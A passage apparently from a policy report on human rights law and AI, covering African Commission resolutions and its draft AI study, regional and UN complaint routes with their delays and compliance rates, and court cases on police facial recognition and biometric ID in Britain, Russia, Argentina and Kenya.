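Resolution 655, on the 2026 elections due in twelve African countries, appears in the ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 86th Ordinary Session* (2026), from March of that year. Wanyama, writing for the digital rights organisation CIPESA, reports that the Commission called on all member states to uphold human rights and the rule of law, and named AI and disinformation among the risks to fair elections. The Commission also expressed concern about violations during the 2025 elections in Tanzania and Cameroon. Wanyama mentions no specific duty concerning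 AI, such as labelling fabricated recordings of candidates.

The Commission did not adopt new resolutions on digital rights to mark World Press Freedom Day, 3 May 2026, although some news reports that month said it had. Development Diaries' *As Africa Adopts New Digital Rights Resolutions* (2026) reported three major new resolutions, on platform accountability, data rights and information integrity. The ACHPR's *Statement commemorating World Press Freedom Day 03 May 2026* (2026) instead recalls three existing resolutions: 630, 631 and Resolution 620, on access to data, which dates from 2024. The ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 87th Ordinary Session* (2026), which covers the session under way that day, lists one resolution on Sudan and four on other subjects, none of which concerns platforms or data.

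Resolution 620 is the most relevant of the three to AI. Development Diaries says it aims to let people see the data that governments and platforms hold about them. People need that access before they can challenge a score. Here too the Commission is writing guidelines. It reviewed a version in March 2026 without adopting it, and the text was still a draft when the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA, 2026) welcomed it in July.

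### The 2025 study

The study promised in Resolution 473 is the Commission's longest treatment of the subject. The ACHPR's *Study on human and peoples’ rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) draws on a literature review, interviews, and a consultation with officials, developers and campaigners in Kigali in autumn 2024. It covers robotics and other new technologies as well as AI, and goes through the Charter right by right.

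On equality, the drafters ask for fairness audits, transparency requirements and ways to obtain redress. They also discuss the groups that Article 18 of the Charter specifically protects: women, children, older people and people with disabilities. Data sets often leave out people with disabilities, so a hiring tool trained on such data could worsen their unemployment, which is already between 70 and 80 per cent among those of working age. The drafters also warn about unequal access to the benefits of AI. About 9 per cent of rural Malawians have internet access, compared with 41 per cent in towns.

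The chapter on peoples' rights contains the study's most original arguments. The drafters read Article 19, which forbids the domination of one people by another, as covering "data colonialism", in which foreign firms collect Africans' data and keep the profits. They treat dependence on foreign systems as a threat to self-determination under Article 20, because whoever controls a government's data analysis may influence its policy. Article 21 requires states to eliminate foreign economic exploitation, particularly by international monopolies. The drafters apply it to the minerals in AI hardware and, elsewhere in the study, to data.

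They link Article 23, on peace, to autonomous weapons and to incitement on social media. As an example of incitement, they cite the killing of an Ethiopian professor during the Tigray war, a case that has since reached the Kenyan courts. Under Article 24, on the environment, they weigh the energy data centres consume against the use of AI to track deforestation and pollution.

A state's lawyers can cite these readings in negotiations with a foreign vendor. The readings would be less useful to a judge, because the drafters rarely say what a government must do to comply. The passage on Article 24 calls for robust regulation but does not specify, for instance, that a state must assess a data centre's water and power demands before licensing it, although *SERAC* would support that requirement. The passage on the right to development discusses mining companies and does not mention AI.

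The ACHPR study is also inconsistent about companies. Its opening chapter leaves open whether the individual duties in Articles 27 to 29 extend to corporations, and notes that the Charter's drafters had human beings in mind. A later chapter states that technology developers, "including legal persons", can be bound by those duties. The later view has some merit, since it would be odd if a programmer had a duty not to discriminate but the firm that employs her did not. But the study does not argue for this view or explain who could sue a company for breaching the duty. The Charter's complaints procedures are for claims against states.

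### Does existing law leave a gap?

The drafters conclude that the existing human rights framework applies to AI but leaves a "notable governance or regulatory gap". One reason they give is that Africa has no dedicated, comprehensive law on these technologies, and related statutes such as data protection acts are scattered. Another is that AI raises new problems because it takes over decisions that people used to make.

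The first reason is circular, because the lack of an AI act is a gap only if the Charter and ordinary statutes do not already deal with the harms. The second reason is more serious, but the drafters support it mainly with an article on autonomous weapons and with what people told them in Kigali. They do not show where a claim under existing law would fail in a civilian case, such as a refused loan or a wrongful arrest.

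The tuberculosis example suggests where such failures would occur. The Charter gives the patients a right, and *SERAC* gives the ministry a duty to test. But no existing text specifies how many local patients a test needs, what rate of missed cases is acceptable, or which official must stop the software if it does badly. A medical devices regulator could settle all three questions under a general health statute, if the country has one with the expertise. The gap in that case is one of detail and capacity, and a broad AI treaty would not fill it either.

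The drafters propose extending the idea of meaningful human control from weapons to any decision that affects fundamental rights. Control is harder to judge in administrative decisions than when a soldier confirms a target. A clerk who approves 300 automated refusals a day formally controls every one, but may not be able to review them properly. The Commission would have to specify how much time, information and authority the clerk needs for that control to be meaningful.

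### From declarations to a treaty

The drafters recommend that the Commission build up to binding law in stages. It would begin with two declarations, one on civilian and one on military uses of AI. It would then write a model law that parliaments can adapt, as it did for access to information in 2013. The last stage would be an African framework convention on AI and human rights, a treaty that sets out general principles and leaves the details to later protocols. They compare it to the UN climate convention, to which states later added the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. They also suggest a working group and a special rapporteur on AI.

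Only the convention would be binding under international law, and only on the states that ratified it. The declarations would be soft law, like the 2019 declaration. The model law would take effect in a country once its parliament enacted it, and it would then be AI-specific legislation.

The order makes sense because the early stages need no government's consent. The Commission can adopt a declaration by itself, whereas AU member states must negotiate, sign and ratify a convention. The AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in June 2014, did not enter into force until June 2023. Media Rights Agenda's *African Special Rapporteur Again Urges African Governments to Refrain from Restricting Internet* shows that the Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression is still asking states to ratify it. An AI convention that took as long would not apply until the mid-2030s, to systems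 very different from those its drafters had in mind.

### Has the Commission adopted the study?

The study was still a draft in May 2026. The Commission's document list gives its title as "DRAFT Study". Biometric Update's *Comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of AI adoption in Africa* reported the Commission's request for comments, and the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law responded with partners from the Digital Rights Alliance Africa in *Comments and Input*. The draft is also inconsistent about the Council of Europe's AI convention, describing it as still in development in one passage and recently adopted in another.

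The Commission's communiqué after each session lists the documents it adopted. The AI study is not among those adopted at the five ordinary sessions from May 2025 to May 2026, which include the two covered by the ACHPR's *Final communiqué of the 84th Ordinary Session* (2025) and *Final communiqué of the 85th ordinary session* (2025). These communiqués also do not record a declaration, model law, working group or special rapporteur on AI. The Commission did address AI in August 2025, in a statement for the International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples, whose theme that year was AI.

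At a session in May 2026, the Commission adopted a study of climate change and human rights and resolved to develop guidelines on the subject, so lack of time does not fully explain the delay.

Until the Commission adopts the AI study, the study has the same weight as a well-researched consultation paper. Lawyers can use its arguments but should not present them to a court as the Commission's interpretation of the Charter. This matters most for the study's claims about data as a resource and companies' duties, which go furthest beyond the Commission's decided cases.

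### Do resolutions change what states do?

The Commission cannot fine a state or strike down a law, so its resolutions can have an effect only by persuading governments or by giving arguments to people who can pressure them.

Many governments do not meet their clear duty to report to the Commission. Article 62 of the Charter obliges each state to report every two years on how it protects Charter rights. In May 2026, according to the Commission, seven of 54 states were up to date, 18 had more than three reports overdue and six had never submitted one. A year earlier, the ACHPR's *Final Communiqué of the 83rd Ordinary Session* (2025) gave almost the same figures of seven, 19 and six. A government that does not submit a report required by treaty is unlikely to change how it uses AI because of a resolution.

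Internet shutdowns offer a closer comparison because the Commission asked states for something simple. In Resolution 580 (2024), it called on them to keep the internet on during elections. Tanzania cut access nationwide on its election day in October 2025. The Special Rapporteur has kept repeating the appeal.

A case from Burkina Faso is more encouraging, though a resolution alone was not enough. In 2010 the Commission called on states to repeal laws that make defamation a crime. Burkina Faso kept its law, and in 2012 a court there sentenced the newspaper editor Lohé Issa Konaté to a year in prison under it. Konaté took the case to the African Court, which ruled in December 2014 that prison sentences for defamation violated freedom of expression. Burkina Faso removed them in 2015, less than a year after this binding judgment.

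The Commission's model law on access to information may have had more influence than most resolutions. Kenya and Malawi passed access-to-information statutes in 2016 and Ghana did so in 2019, all after the Commission published its model. It is hard to say how much the model contributed, since local campaigns began much earlier, and Ghana's first bill dated from 1999. One of the resolutions listed by ACHPR (2026) calls for a study of how far states have implemented the Commission's soft law on access to information.

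There is no public evidence that Resolutions 473, 630, 631 or 655 have led any state to change an AI system, a contract or a law. For 630 and 631, this is partly because they call for so little from states until the guidelines appear. Resolution 473 has called for more since 2021, and states could have acted on it. For now, it is probably most useful in litigation. A judge who already has to decide whether a ministry took reasonable steps could treat it as evidence that the ministry knew imported systems needed local testing.

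## Where can a person enforce these treaty duties?

A person harmed by an AI system usually has to begin in a national court, even when her best argument comes from a treaty, because most international bodies will not hear her until she has tried the courts at home. Only a national judge can order a police force to switch off its cameras and punish officers who ignore the order. How she can use the treaty in that court depends on how her country brings treaties into its own law.

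### Treaties before national judges

Article 2(6) of Kenya's 2010 constitution makes every treaty that Kenya ratifies part of Kenyan law. A Kenyan lawyer can therefore plead the right to privacy in Article 17 of the ICCPR without waiting for Parliament to pass a statute. Kenya's Supreme Court narrowed this effect in *Mitu-Bell Welfare Society* (2021), an eviction case, ruling that treaties rank below the constitution and that judges use them mainly to interpret it or to fill gaps in Kenyan law. Kenya's constitution already protects privacy, so in a surveillance case the treaty mostly adds detail, such as the Human Rights Committee's conditions for using facial recognition at protests.

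In Nigeria a treaty has no force in court until the National Assembly enacts it. Nigeria enacted the African Charter in 1983 but has never enacted the ICCPR. In *Abacha v Fawehinmi* (2000) the Supreme Court held that the Charter Act prevails over ordinary statutes, though not over the constitution. The Act helps most with rights that the constitution does not make enforceable. The constitution's passages on health, for example, are only policy goals, but courts can enforce the Charter's right to health. In *Odafe* (2004) a Federal High Court judge relied on that right in ruling that the state had to treat prisoners living with HIV. Patients sent home because of faulty screening software could bring the same kind of claim.

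The United States ratified the ICCPR in 1992 but declared that its main articles were not self-executing, so nobody can sue under them unless Congress passes a law allowing it. Congress has not passed one, and in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) the Supreme Court accepted that the Covenant by itself creates no obligations that federal courts can enforce. If American police arrest someone because of a false facial recognition match, that person has to rely on the US Constitution or an ordinary statute.

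None of these three countries has joined the ICCPR's complaints procedure either, so if their courts reject a privacy claim, the claimant cannot take it to the Human Rights Committee.

### A complaint under the ICCPR, step by step

The complaints procedure has its own treaty, the First Optional Protocol, which about two-thirds of the Covenant's parties have ratified. Mauritius is one of them, and Maharajah Madhewoo's complaint against it shows how each stage works.

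In 2013 Mauritius passed a law for a new identity card with a chip holding the citizen's fingerprints, and the government planned to store the same information in a central database. Madhewoo objected, and the rule on exhaustion of domestic remedies required him to start in the Mauritian courts. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Mauritius accepted the compulsory fingerprinting but not the central storage. According to Weatherby (2021, *UN Human Rights Committee holds that the Mauritius ID Card Scheme is*), the government then scrapped the database and kept the fingerprints on the cards. Madhewoo appealed to the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Mauritius, and lost in October 2016, which left him no further domestic court to try.

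A complainant must also have victim status. The Committee later decided Madhewoo's complaint on its merits, although he had not applied for a card when the Privy Council heard his case. He could point to a law that required every adult citizen to carry the card. Someone who only suspects that a welfare office has given her a secret fraud score may fail at this stage because she has no such law to point to.

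A complainant writes to the Committee, giving their name, and needs no lawyer and pays no fee. The same matter must not be pending before another international body, and the Committee may reject a complaint as an abuse if it arrives more than five years after the last national ruling. The state has six months to answer. The Committee registered Madhewoo's complaint in 2018 and adopted its views on 24 March 2021. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2021) shows that two members, Shuichi Furuya and Gentian Zyberi, dissented.

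The majority found that Mauritius had violated Article 17 because it had not given sufficient guarantees that the fingerprints on its identity cards would be secure, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Storing biometric data on identity cards violates privacy* (2021). JURIST's *UN rights body finds Mauritius ID card law contrary to right to* (2021) adds that the Committee was concerned about abuse by anyone who gained access to the data. The Committee did not rule out all use of fingerprints on identity cards, so a government that loses on this ground can keep its system if it adds proper safeguards. The same would be true of many AI systems.

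The Committee issues Views rather than judgments, and most governments do not regard them as legally binding. It asked Mauritius to review its grounds for storing fingerprints on identity cards and to give Madhewoo an effective remedy. Mauritius had 180 days to report back, according to Power Law Africa's *Human Rights Committee finds Mauritian biometric identity scheme violates right to privacy*. In the last stage, follow-up, the Committee grades the state's reply against what it asked for.

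### What Mauritius did afterwards

The largest changes came before the Committee issued its views. Chiumbu's *Factors influencing public oversight of digital surveillance for intelligence purposes* describes how street protests and court challenges led the government to suspend the project, review it in 2015 and pass a stronger data protection law in 2017.

Since the views, the government has replaced the card but has not given up on biometrics. It issued three new sets of regulations and launched a new smart card in February 2024, according to Chan-Meetoo and Chiumbu's *Smart and Mobile ID in Mauritius*. The new card was also supposed to hold fingerprint data. A consortium led by the French company Thales has a ten-year contract to supply cards with an electronic chip, according to Biometric Update's *Thales-led consortium wins Mauritius’ digital ID card and wallet contract*. In January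 2025, a new minister promised that the planned mobile version of the card would contain no biometric data.

That promise partly meets Madhewoo's objection, but Chan-Meetoo and Chiumbu do not attribute it to the Committee. They also recommend that outside experts audit the card system's security, which suggests that they still doubted the safeguards. Section 44 of the 2017 data protection law lets the Prime Minister exempt personal data from any part of the law on grounds of national security, and Chiumbu notes that this exception extends to a network of about 4,000 police cameras. In Biometric Update's *There's no digital ID without data protection*, the country's data protection commissioner explains that Mauritius is rewriting the law in 2026 to match the European Union's rules, so that the EU will recognise it as a safe destination for data. Trade may therefore be doing more than the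 Committee to improve the safeguards.

### The African Commission

Someone in Kenya or Nigeria cannot complain to the Human Rights Committee but can complain to the African Commission, as can people almost everywhere else in Africa. Under Article 55 the Commission takes up a complaint, which it calls a communication, if a majority of its members agree. Article 56 then sets seven conditions. The complaint must:

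1. name its author;
2. be compatible with the African Charter and the AU's founding treaty;
3. avoid insulting language about the state or the AU;
4. rest on more than news reports;
5. follow the exhaustion of domestic remedies, unless these are unduly slow;
6. arrive within a reasonable time after that;
7. not concern a case that another international body has already settled.

The fourth condition matters for AI because the public often learns about a government's system from journalists. A campaign group that reads about a police contract for facial recognition would need further evidence, such as the contract itself or a statement from someone officers stopped.

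Article 56 of the African Charter does not require a complainant to be a victim. The campaign groups that brought *SERAC v Nigeria*, a case about oil pollution, had suffered no injury themselves. The African Commission is therefore the most promising international body for a complaint about a secret system, since a group could challenge the system as a whole without finding a person who can prove that it scored her.

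The Commission is slow, however. The ACHPR's *58th and 59th Activity Reports* list 177 pending communications for the year to October 2025. In 2025 the Commission decided eight communications on their merits. Judging by the years in their case numbers, the complainants had waited three to twelve years, typically seven or eight. Okoloise (2024), in *Systematising monitoring*, estimates that the Commission has received about 900 communications since 1987 and dealt with roughly two-thirds of them.

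States cause part of the delay. Fewer than half of the states facing a complaint respond to the Commission, according to IHRDA's *Oral Intervention on the Activity Report of the Working Group on Communications* (2026), a statement by a Gambia-based legal organisation that litigates before the Commission. The Commission can act faster by asking for provisional measures, which are meant to prevent irreparable harm while a case is pending, but it did so in only one case that year. It also sent 44 letters of urgent appeal, and most got no reply.

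### The African Court and the states that left

Few people can bring a case to the African Court. Its founding treaty, a protocol to the African Charter, has 34 parties. Under Article 34(6) of that protocol, an individual or a campaign group can sue a state only if the state has also made a declaration accepting such cases. A group must also have observer status with the African Commission, which 592 organisations had by late 2025. The conditions in Article 56 of the Charter apply here too.

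Twelve states have ever made the declaration, and as of July 2026 seven declarations remain in force, according to Amnesty International's *20 Years of the African Court* (2026). The seven states are Burkina Faso, Gambia, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Malawi, Mali and Niger. Five others have withdrawn:

| State | Year of withdrawal | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 2016 | The Court accepted a case whose applicants included a man convicted of genocide |
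| Tanzania | 2019 | More judgments than against any other state, many on unfair criminal trials |
| Benin | 2020 | Orders in favour of businessmen, one of them with the Court's largest award |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 2020 | An order to release opposition politicians before an election |
| Tunisia | 2025 | Rulings against presidential decrees on parliament and judges |

The Court held in 2016 that states may withdraw their declarations on one year's notice, without affecting pending cases. Tunisia's withdrawal therefore took effect on 7 March 2026 (allAfrica, 2025). Amnesty International criticises the 2016 ruling because Article 34(6) uses "shall" for making the declaration, whereas the equivalent rule for the International Court of Justice uses "may". This is a good point, but Article 34(6) sets no deadline, so a state that has never made a declaration can say it will do so later. *The folly of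 asking states to voluntarily submit to a higher power* (Tardzenyuy, 2026) treats the states' reluctance as realpolitik.

The withdrawals have greatly reduced the Court's work, since the five states account for more than 85 per cent of its cases, according to the legal scholar Ayeni. A claimant who wants a harmful AI system switched off needs an urgent order, which the Court can issue within months. But Côte d'Ivoire withdrew a few days after the Court ordered it to release the politicians, and Benin withdrew within weeks of an order to halt the seizure of a property. An order to shut down police cameras before an election would risk prompting another withdrawal.

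A final judgment takes longer. The seven judgments that Amnesty International identifies as landmarks took between one and seven years, counting from the year of filing, with a median of four. The case about toxic waste in Abidjan took seven. Poor claimants also struggle to find a lawyer, since the Court granted only four of the 52 legal aid requests it reviewed in 2025.

People in the other 27 states that have ratified the protocol depend on the African Commission to refer their cases to the Court. The Commission has done this three times, most recently in 2013. In one of those cases, the Court ruled in favour of the Ogiek, an Indigenous people whom Kenya had evicted from their forest. The Commission and the Court agreed guidelines on referrals in June 2025, and by May 2026 the Commission was preparing a first group of cases for possible referral.

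### Why the ECOWAS Court is easier to reach

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) is a regional economic bloc whose court has heard human rights cases since 2005. A state accepts the court's jurisdiction over these cases by belonging to the bloc, so it can shut claimants out only by leaving, as Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger did in January 2025. People in Benin and Côte d'Ivoire can no longer sue in the African Court, but they can still sue in the ECOWAS court.

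A claimant before the court must be a victim or closely connected to one. The only other conditions for filing are that the application is not anonymous and that the same matter is not before another international court. Claimants do not have to exhaust domestic remedies first, so they can skip years of national litigation.

The ECOWAS Court interpreted the requirement that applicants be victims generously in *Amnesty International Togo v The Togolese Republic* (2020). Togo had cut internet access in September 2017 during protests calling for a limit on presidential terms, and seven organisations and a journalist sued. The government argued that organisations were not people and so could not be victims, and that it had acted to stop incitement that might have led to civil war. The court held that a legal person can have some rights, including freedom of expression, and that the organisations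 needed the internet for their work. It said that internet access was not strictly a human right, but was so closely tied to free expression that a state could interfere with it only under a law that specified the grounds.

The ECOWAS Court ruled against Togo over its internet shutdown. It ordered Togo to pay damages, adopt a legal framework that protects free expression, and not shut the internet down again (Media Defence's *ECOWAS Court Finds Togo Violated FoE with Internet Shutdown*). The damages were 16 million CFA francs, or two million for each applicant, and the judgment came in June 2020, eighteen months after the applicants filed (Newsdiaryonline's *ECOWAS Court fines Togolese Govt. 16m CFA*).

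The court acted even faster on Nigeria's Twitter ban. The government suspended the platform in June 2021, days after Twitter deleted a post by President Muhammadu Buhari. SERAP, a Nigerian campaign group, and many individual users sued. Within three weeks of the ban, the court barred the government from prosecuting people for using Twitter while the case was pending. In July 2022 it ruled that the ban had violated the right to free expression under the African Charter and the ICCPR. Nigeria had lifted the ban six months earlier, so the interim order probably helped users more than the judgment did.

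These rulings did not deter Senegal, which shut down internet services and social media in June and July 2023. In May 2025, the court found that Senegal had violated the right to work as well as free expression (Internet Society's *ECOWAS Court Finds Senegal in Violation of Freedom of Expression* (2025)). A judgment binds only the state that lost, and Senegal had not been a party to the earlier cases.

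The rule from the Togo case carries over to AI quite directly. If a government needs a specific law before it cuts off the internet, it also needs one before it uses software to remove posts or identify protesters. Here too, the claim would be against the state, not the company that sold the software.

### Do states comply?

| Body | Must complainants try national courts first? | Outcome | Time from filing to decision |
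|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Committee | Yes | Views | About three years in *Madhewoo* |
| African Commission | Yes | Recommendations | Typically seven or eight years (2025 decisions) |
| African Court | Yes | Binding judgment | Median of four years (seven landmark judgments) |
| ECOWAS Court | No | Binding judgment | Thirteen months to two years in the three cases above |

The clearest compliance figures come from the African Court. It had found violations in 104 cases by the end of 2025, and Amnesty International reports that states had fully implemented two of the judgments and partly implemented ten. The Court had received no information on the remaining 88 per cent or so. Some of those states may have partly complied without reporting it, so the true rate could be higher than 2 per cent, but Amnesty International's research gives little reason to think it is much higher. Côte d'Ivoire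 does not appear to have begun any of the measures the Court ordered over the toxic waste, and Kenya has not published the Ogiek judgment.

Both judgments that have been fully complied with are against Burkina Faso. One is the Konaté defamation judgment, which the state could mostly satisfy by changing a law. Some orders about AI would also cost little to carry out, such as an order to publish the rules for a watchlist. But low cost does not guarantee compliance. IHRDA describes a case in which South Sudan has not restored a complainant's nationality documents, although doing so would cost it almost nothing.

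In its 2025 activity report, the African Commission described compliance with its decisions as low but gave no percentage. In December 2025 it called the lack of data on implementation a major challenge and published a list of its decisions since 1994 that need following up (Media Rights Agenda's *ACHPR Conducts Audit of Unimplemented Decisions, Issues Recommendations to Facilitate Monitoring*). An academic count of decisions from 1994 to 2004 found full compliance in six of 44 cases. In 2025 the Endorois were still writing to the Commission, through campaign groups, about implementation of the decision they won in 2009.

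The Human Rights Committee grades states' replies case by case, so there is no overall compliance rate to compare with the African Court's. Each ECOWAS member state chooses the authority that enforces the ECOWAS Court's judgments, and governments have left many of those judgments unenforced. A binding judgment therefore does not ensure that a state obeys, but it does help a claimant who goes back to a national judge, because she can present a court's judgment instead of a recommendation.

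### Has any of these bodies decided a case about AI?

None of the rulings described here depended on software that learns from data to classify people or predict what they will do. The closest concern fingerprints on a card and access to the internet. The African Court has had few chances to consider such software. Its 147 judgments on the merits involve only 11 states. More than two-thirds of the judgments are against Tanzania, and most are about criminal trials. The newest communication that the African Commission decided on the merits in 2025 dates from 2022. At the Commission's current pace, a complaint filed in 2026 about a new welfare algorithm would get a decision in about 2033.

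An advisory opinion is a faster way to get the African Court to interpret the Charter. AU member states, AU organs and African organisations that the AU recognises can request one without a victim or earlier litigation. In 2020 the Pan African Lawyers Union asked the Court how states should handle elections during a pandemic. The Court answered in July 2021 with specific conditions for postponing a vote, including consultation with health authorities and a law that defines when postponement is allowed. It could set similar conditions for facial recognition or automated welfare decisions. An opinion would not bind states, but national judges across the continent could cite it.

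The Court has ruled that observer status with the African Commission does not entitle a group to ask it for an opinion, so most human rights groups would have to persuade an AU organ, or an organisation with closer ties to the AU, to make the request for them. No state has asked the Court for an opinion in its 20 years.

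## Have courts stopped facial recognition and biometric identification?

Courts in Britain, Argentina and Kenya have ruled against systems that identify people by their faces or fingerprints, and the European Court of Human Rights has ruled against the Moscow police. None of them banned the technology. In most of these cases the authorities lost because they had no adequate rules or safeguards, and they could then add them and try again.

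| Case | Rights pleaded | Deciding step | Order | What the authority did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bridges*, South Wales (2020) | Privacy, data protection, equality | Legal basis | Declaration that the police acted unlawfully | Resumed in 2022 under new rules |
| *Thompson and Carlo*, London (2026) | Privacy, expression, assembly | Legal basis, which the police satisfied | Claim dismissed | Expanded its use |
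| *Glukhin*, Moscow (2023) | Expression, privacy | Necessity | €9,800 in damages | Russia refuses to comply |
| Fugitive recognition, Buenos Aires (2022, 2023) | Privacy, data protection, equality | Legal basis | System off until oversight works | Sought to restart it |
| Huduma Namba, Kenya (2020) | Privacy, equality | Legal basis; necessity for DNA and location data | No launch without proper rules | Issued rules, then cards |
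| Huduma Namba, Kenya (2021) | Data protection | Missing impact assessment | Rollout quashed | Next government dropped it |
| Maisha Namba, Kenya (from 2023) | Data protection, public participation | Missing impact assessment | Temporary halts | Resumed |

### South Wales: who and where

Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police tried out live facial recognition about 50 times at public events. Software compared each face in a camera feed with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and deleted the faces that matched nobody. It may have scanned 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), a press summary of the judgment. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who was not on a watchlist, was near the cameras twice, once on a shopping street and once at a defence exhibition. He challenged the trials under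 the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, data protection law, and the duty of British public bodies to consider whether their policies might discriminate.

Bridges lost in 2019 but won three of his five grounds of appeal in August 2020. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal found two "critical defects" in the rules, which did not properly settle who could go on a watchlist or where the police could put the cameras. One police document let officers add "other persons where intelligence is required", which the judges thought could cover anyone of interest to the police. On location, the force could point only to a description of the events it had already attended. The scanning was therefore not "in accordance with the law". A published local policy would have been an acceptable form of law, so the force did not need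 an act of Parliament to fix this.

The other two successful grounds concerned the force's preparation. It had based its data protection impact assessment (DPIA), the written risk analysis that the law requires, on the mistaken view that the scanning did not infringe Article 8. It had also not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges saw no clear evidence that it was, but the force had a duty to check.

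South Wales Police did not appeal. It resumed using live facial recognition in 2022, the same year the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, published national guidance on it.

### The argument Bridges lost

The judges had already found no adequate legal basis, so they did not need to consider whether the scanning was proportionate, but they did so because both sides had argued the point. On appeal, Bridges disputed only the balance between benefit and harm. He did not dispute that the aim was important, that the cameras served it, or that no less intrusive method would have been enough.

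The first deployment had led to two arrests, and at the second the software had recognised someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. The judges weighed these benefits against the effect on Bridges, whose face data was processed and deleted almost instantly. He asked them to also count the effect on everyone else who had walked past, but they refused, saying that a very slight impact "cannot become weightier simply because other people were also affected".

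This reasoning favours mass surveillance, because most of its harm comes from its scale. One scan of one shopper does almost nothing to her. If the police scan everyone in a city centre every day, nobody can go there unchecked, and a court that considers one shopper at a time will miss that effect. But the judges said that when somebody challenges a general measure, such as a policy or a statute, it may well be right to weigh its impact on everyone affected. Bridges had complained about how he was affected on two particular days.

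### London writes its rules down

In February 2024 police near London Bridge station stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after the Metropolitan Police's software matched him with his brother, who was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. The officers doubted the match but questioned Thompson anyway, made him prove who he was, and threatened to arrest him when he would not give his fingerprints. He sued with Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, who feared that the cameras would deter people from protesting.

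The Met replaced its policy in September 2024 and paid Thompson a settlement. The claimants credit their case with both results, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. The case clearly led to the payment, but it is less clear that it led to the new policy. The Met decided to review the old policy three weeks after the stop, which was two months before the claimants filed their case.

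They then challenged the new policy and lost, in April 2026. As Holgate and Farbey (2026), in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, explain, the policy allows live facial recognition in only three situations:

- in a hotspot for crime or missing persons;
- to protect a major event or critical infrastructure, such as the Notting Hill Carnival or Heathrow Airport;
- where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be in a particular place.

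A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for that police district. The policy separately lists who may go on each watchlist. A senior officer must decide that each deployment is proportionate, and the software must delete unmatched face data immediately.

The claimants argued that these limits mean little in practice. Their expert, Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, calculated that the policy let the Met place cameras in 85 per cent of its area, including the hotspots. A later calculation gave 62 per cent. The judges refused to admit his reports. They were concerned with whether rules or individual officers decide where the cameras go, and a rule can be clear while covering most of a city. If the policy allowed a camera on every street, everyone would know what to expect, though the policy might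 still be open to the separate objection that it was disproportionate.

The reasoning is weaker on the link between a watchlist and the place where it is used. People suspected of the kind of crime that makes an area a hotspot go on the list for that area, but serious offenders and people wanted by the courts can go on any list, wherever they live. The judges accepted this because the other safeguards still apply and because, in their view, adding names to a list does not increase the intrusion on passers-by. That is true of a passer-by who matches nobody, but less true of someone like Thompson, because each added name is another person the software could mistake him for. The Met's watchlists in 2023 and 2024 held roughly 10,000 to 17,000 names, about twenty times as many as those in South Wales.

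### What the London claimants left out

Thompson and Carlo challenged a general policy, the type of case in which the Court of Appeal had suggested counting everyone affected. But they did not argue that the policy was disproportionate. They did not develop a discrimination claim either, and the judges described the risk of racial bias as "no more than faintly asserted". Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the case's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

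The omission is understandable, because a claim about missing rules can succeed on the documents alone, whereas a claim about balance needs figures that the police hold. Some of those figures are now public. Between January and early September 2024, the Met had one false alert for every 33,435 faces. In July of that year it raised the similarity score needed for an alert, which should have reduced the rate. The Met says a test it commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory, the British measurement institute, found no statistically significant differences in identification rates, but nobody referred the judges to the text of the report.

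The Met's win means that a published policy can be a sufficient legal basis for live facial recognition, without a dedicated statute, if it limits the purposes, the watchlist and the locations. The High Court's press summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026) treats the policy's compulsory assessment of effects on protest as a real safeguard. Police in London may therefore still consider using the cameras at protests, although the Human Rights Committee asked Britain in 2024 to stop using them there.

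Thompson is seeking to appeal, supported by the campaign described in Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*. No appeal ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

### After the judgment

Most of the cameras in the London case were movable, and the police set them up for a few hours. Holgate and Farbey declined to consider permanent systems, such as the one the Met had recently installed in Croydon, because doing so would involve speculation. Two months later the Met announced it would extend static cameras to the West End and Soho. During the six-month Croydon pilot, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

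The Met plans to put dozens of cameras on street furniture, which will scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day (Foot, 2026, *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*). At 300,000 faces a day, the 2024 false-alert rate would produce about nine mistaken alerts daily. *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (Crow's Nest, 2026) gives December as the start date for permanent cameras on Oxford Street. In November, the Met began a trial in which 100 officers carry handheld devices that scan a person's face on the spot (Big Brother Watch, 2026).

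The April ruling does not settle whether either use is lawful. The 2024 policy covers a dedicated camera system that compares everyone in its view with a watchlist, so an officer's choice to scan one person with a handheld device raises a different question about discretion. The British government has promised a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition, which would be AI-specific legislation that the courts did not require.

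### Moscow: a use that rules could not save

The Council of Europe's *[DRAFT] Handbook on human rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) confirms that the European Convention applies to AI, including in states that have not joined the Council's newer AI treaty. The European Court of Human Rights first ruled on facial recognition in *Glukhin v Russia* in July 2023.

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained protester. The police found pictures of him on Telegram and arrested him in the underground a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for not giving notice of a one-person demonstration. Glukhin said the police had used facial recognition, first to identify him and then to find him through the underground's cameras. He could not prove it, because Russian law did not require officers to record their use of the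 software. The European Court of Human Rights accepted his account, because nothing else explained how the police had identified him so quickly and the government did not expressly deny using facial recognition.

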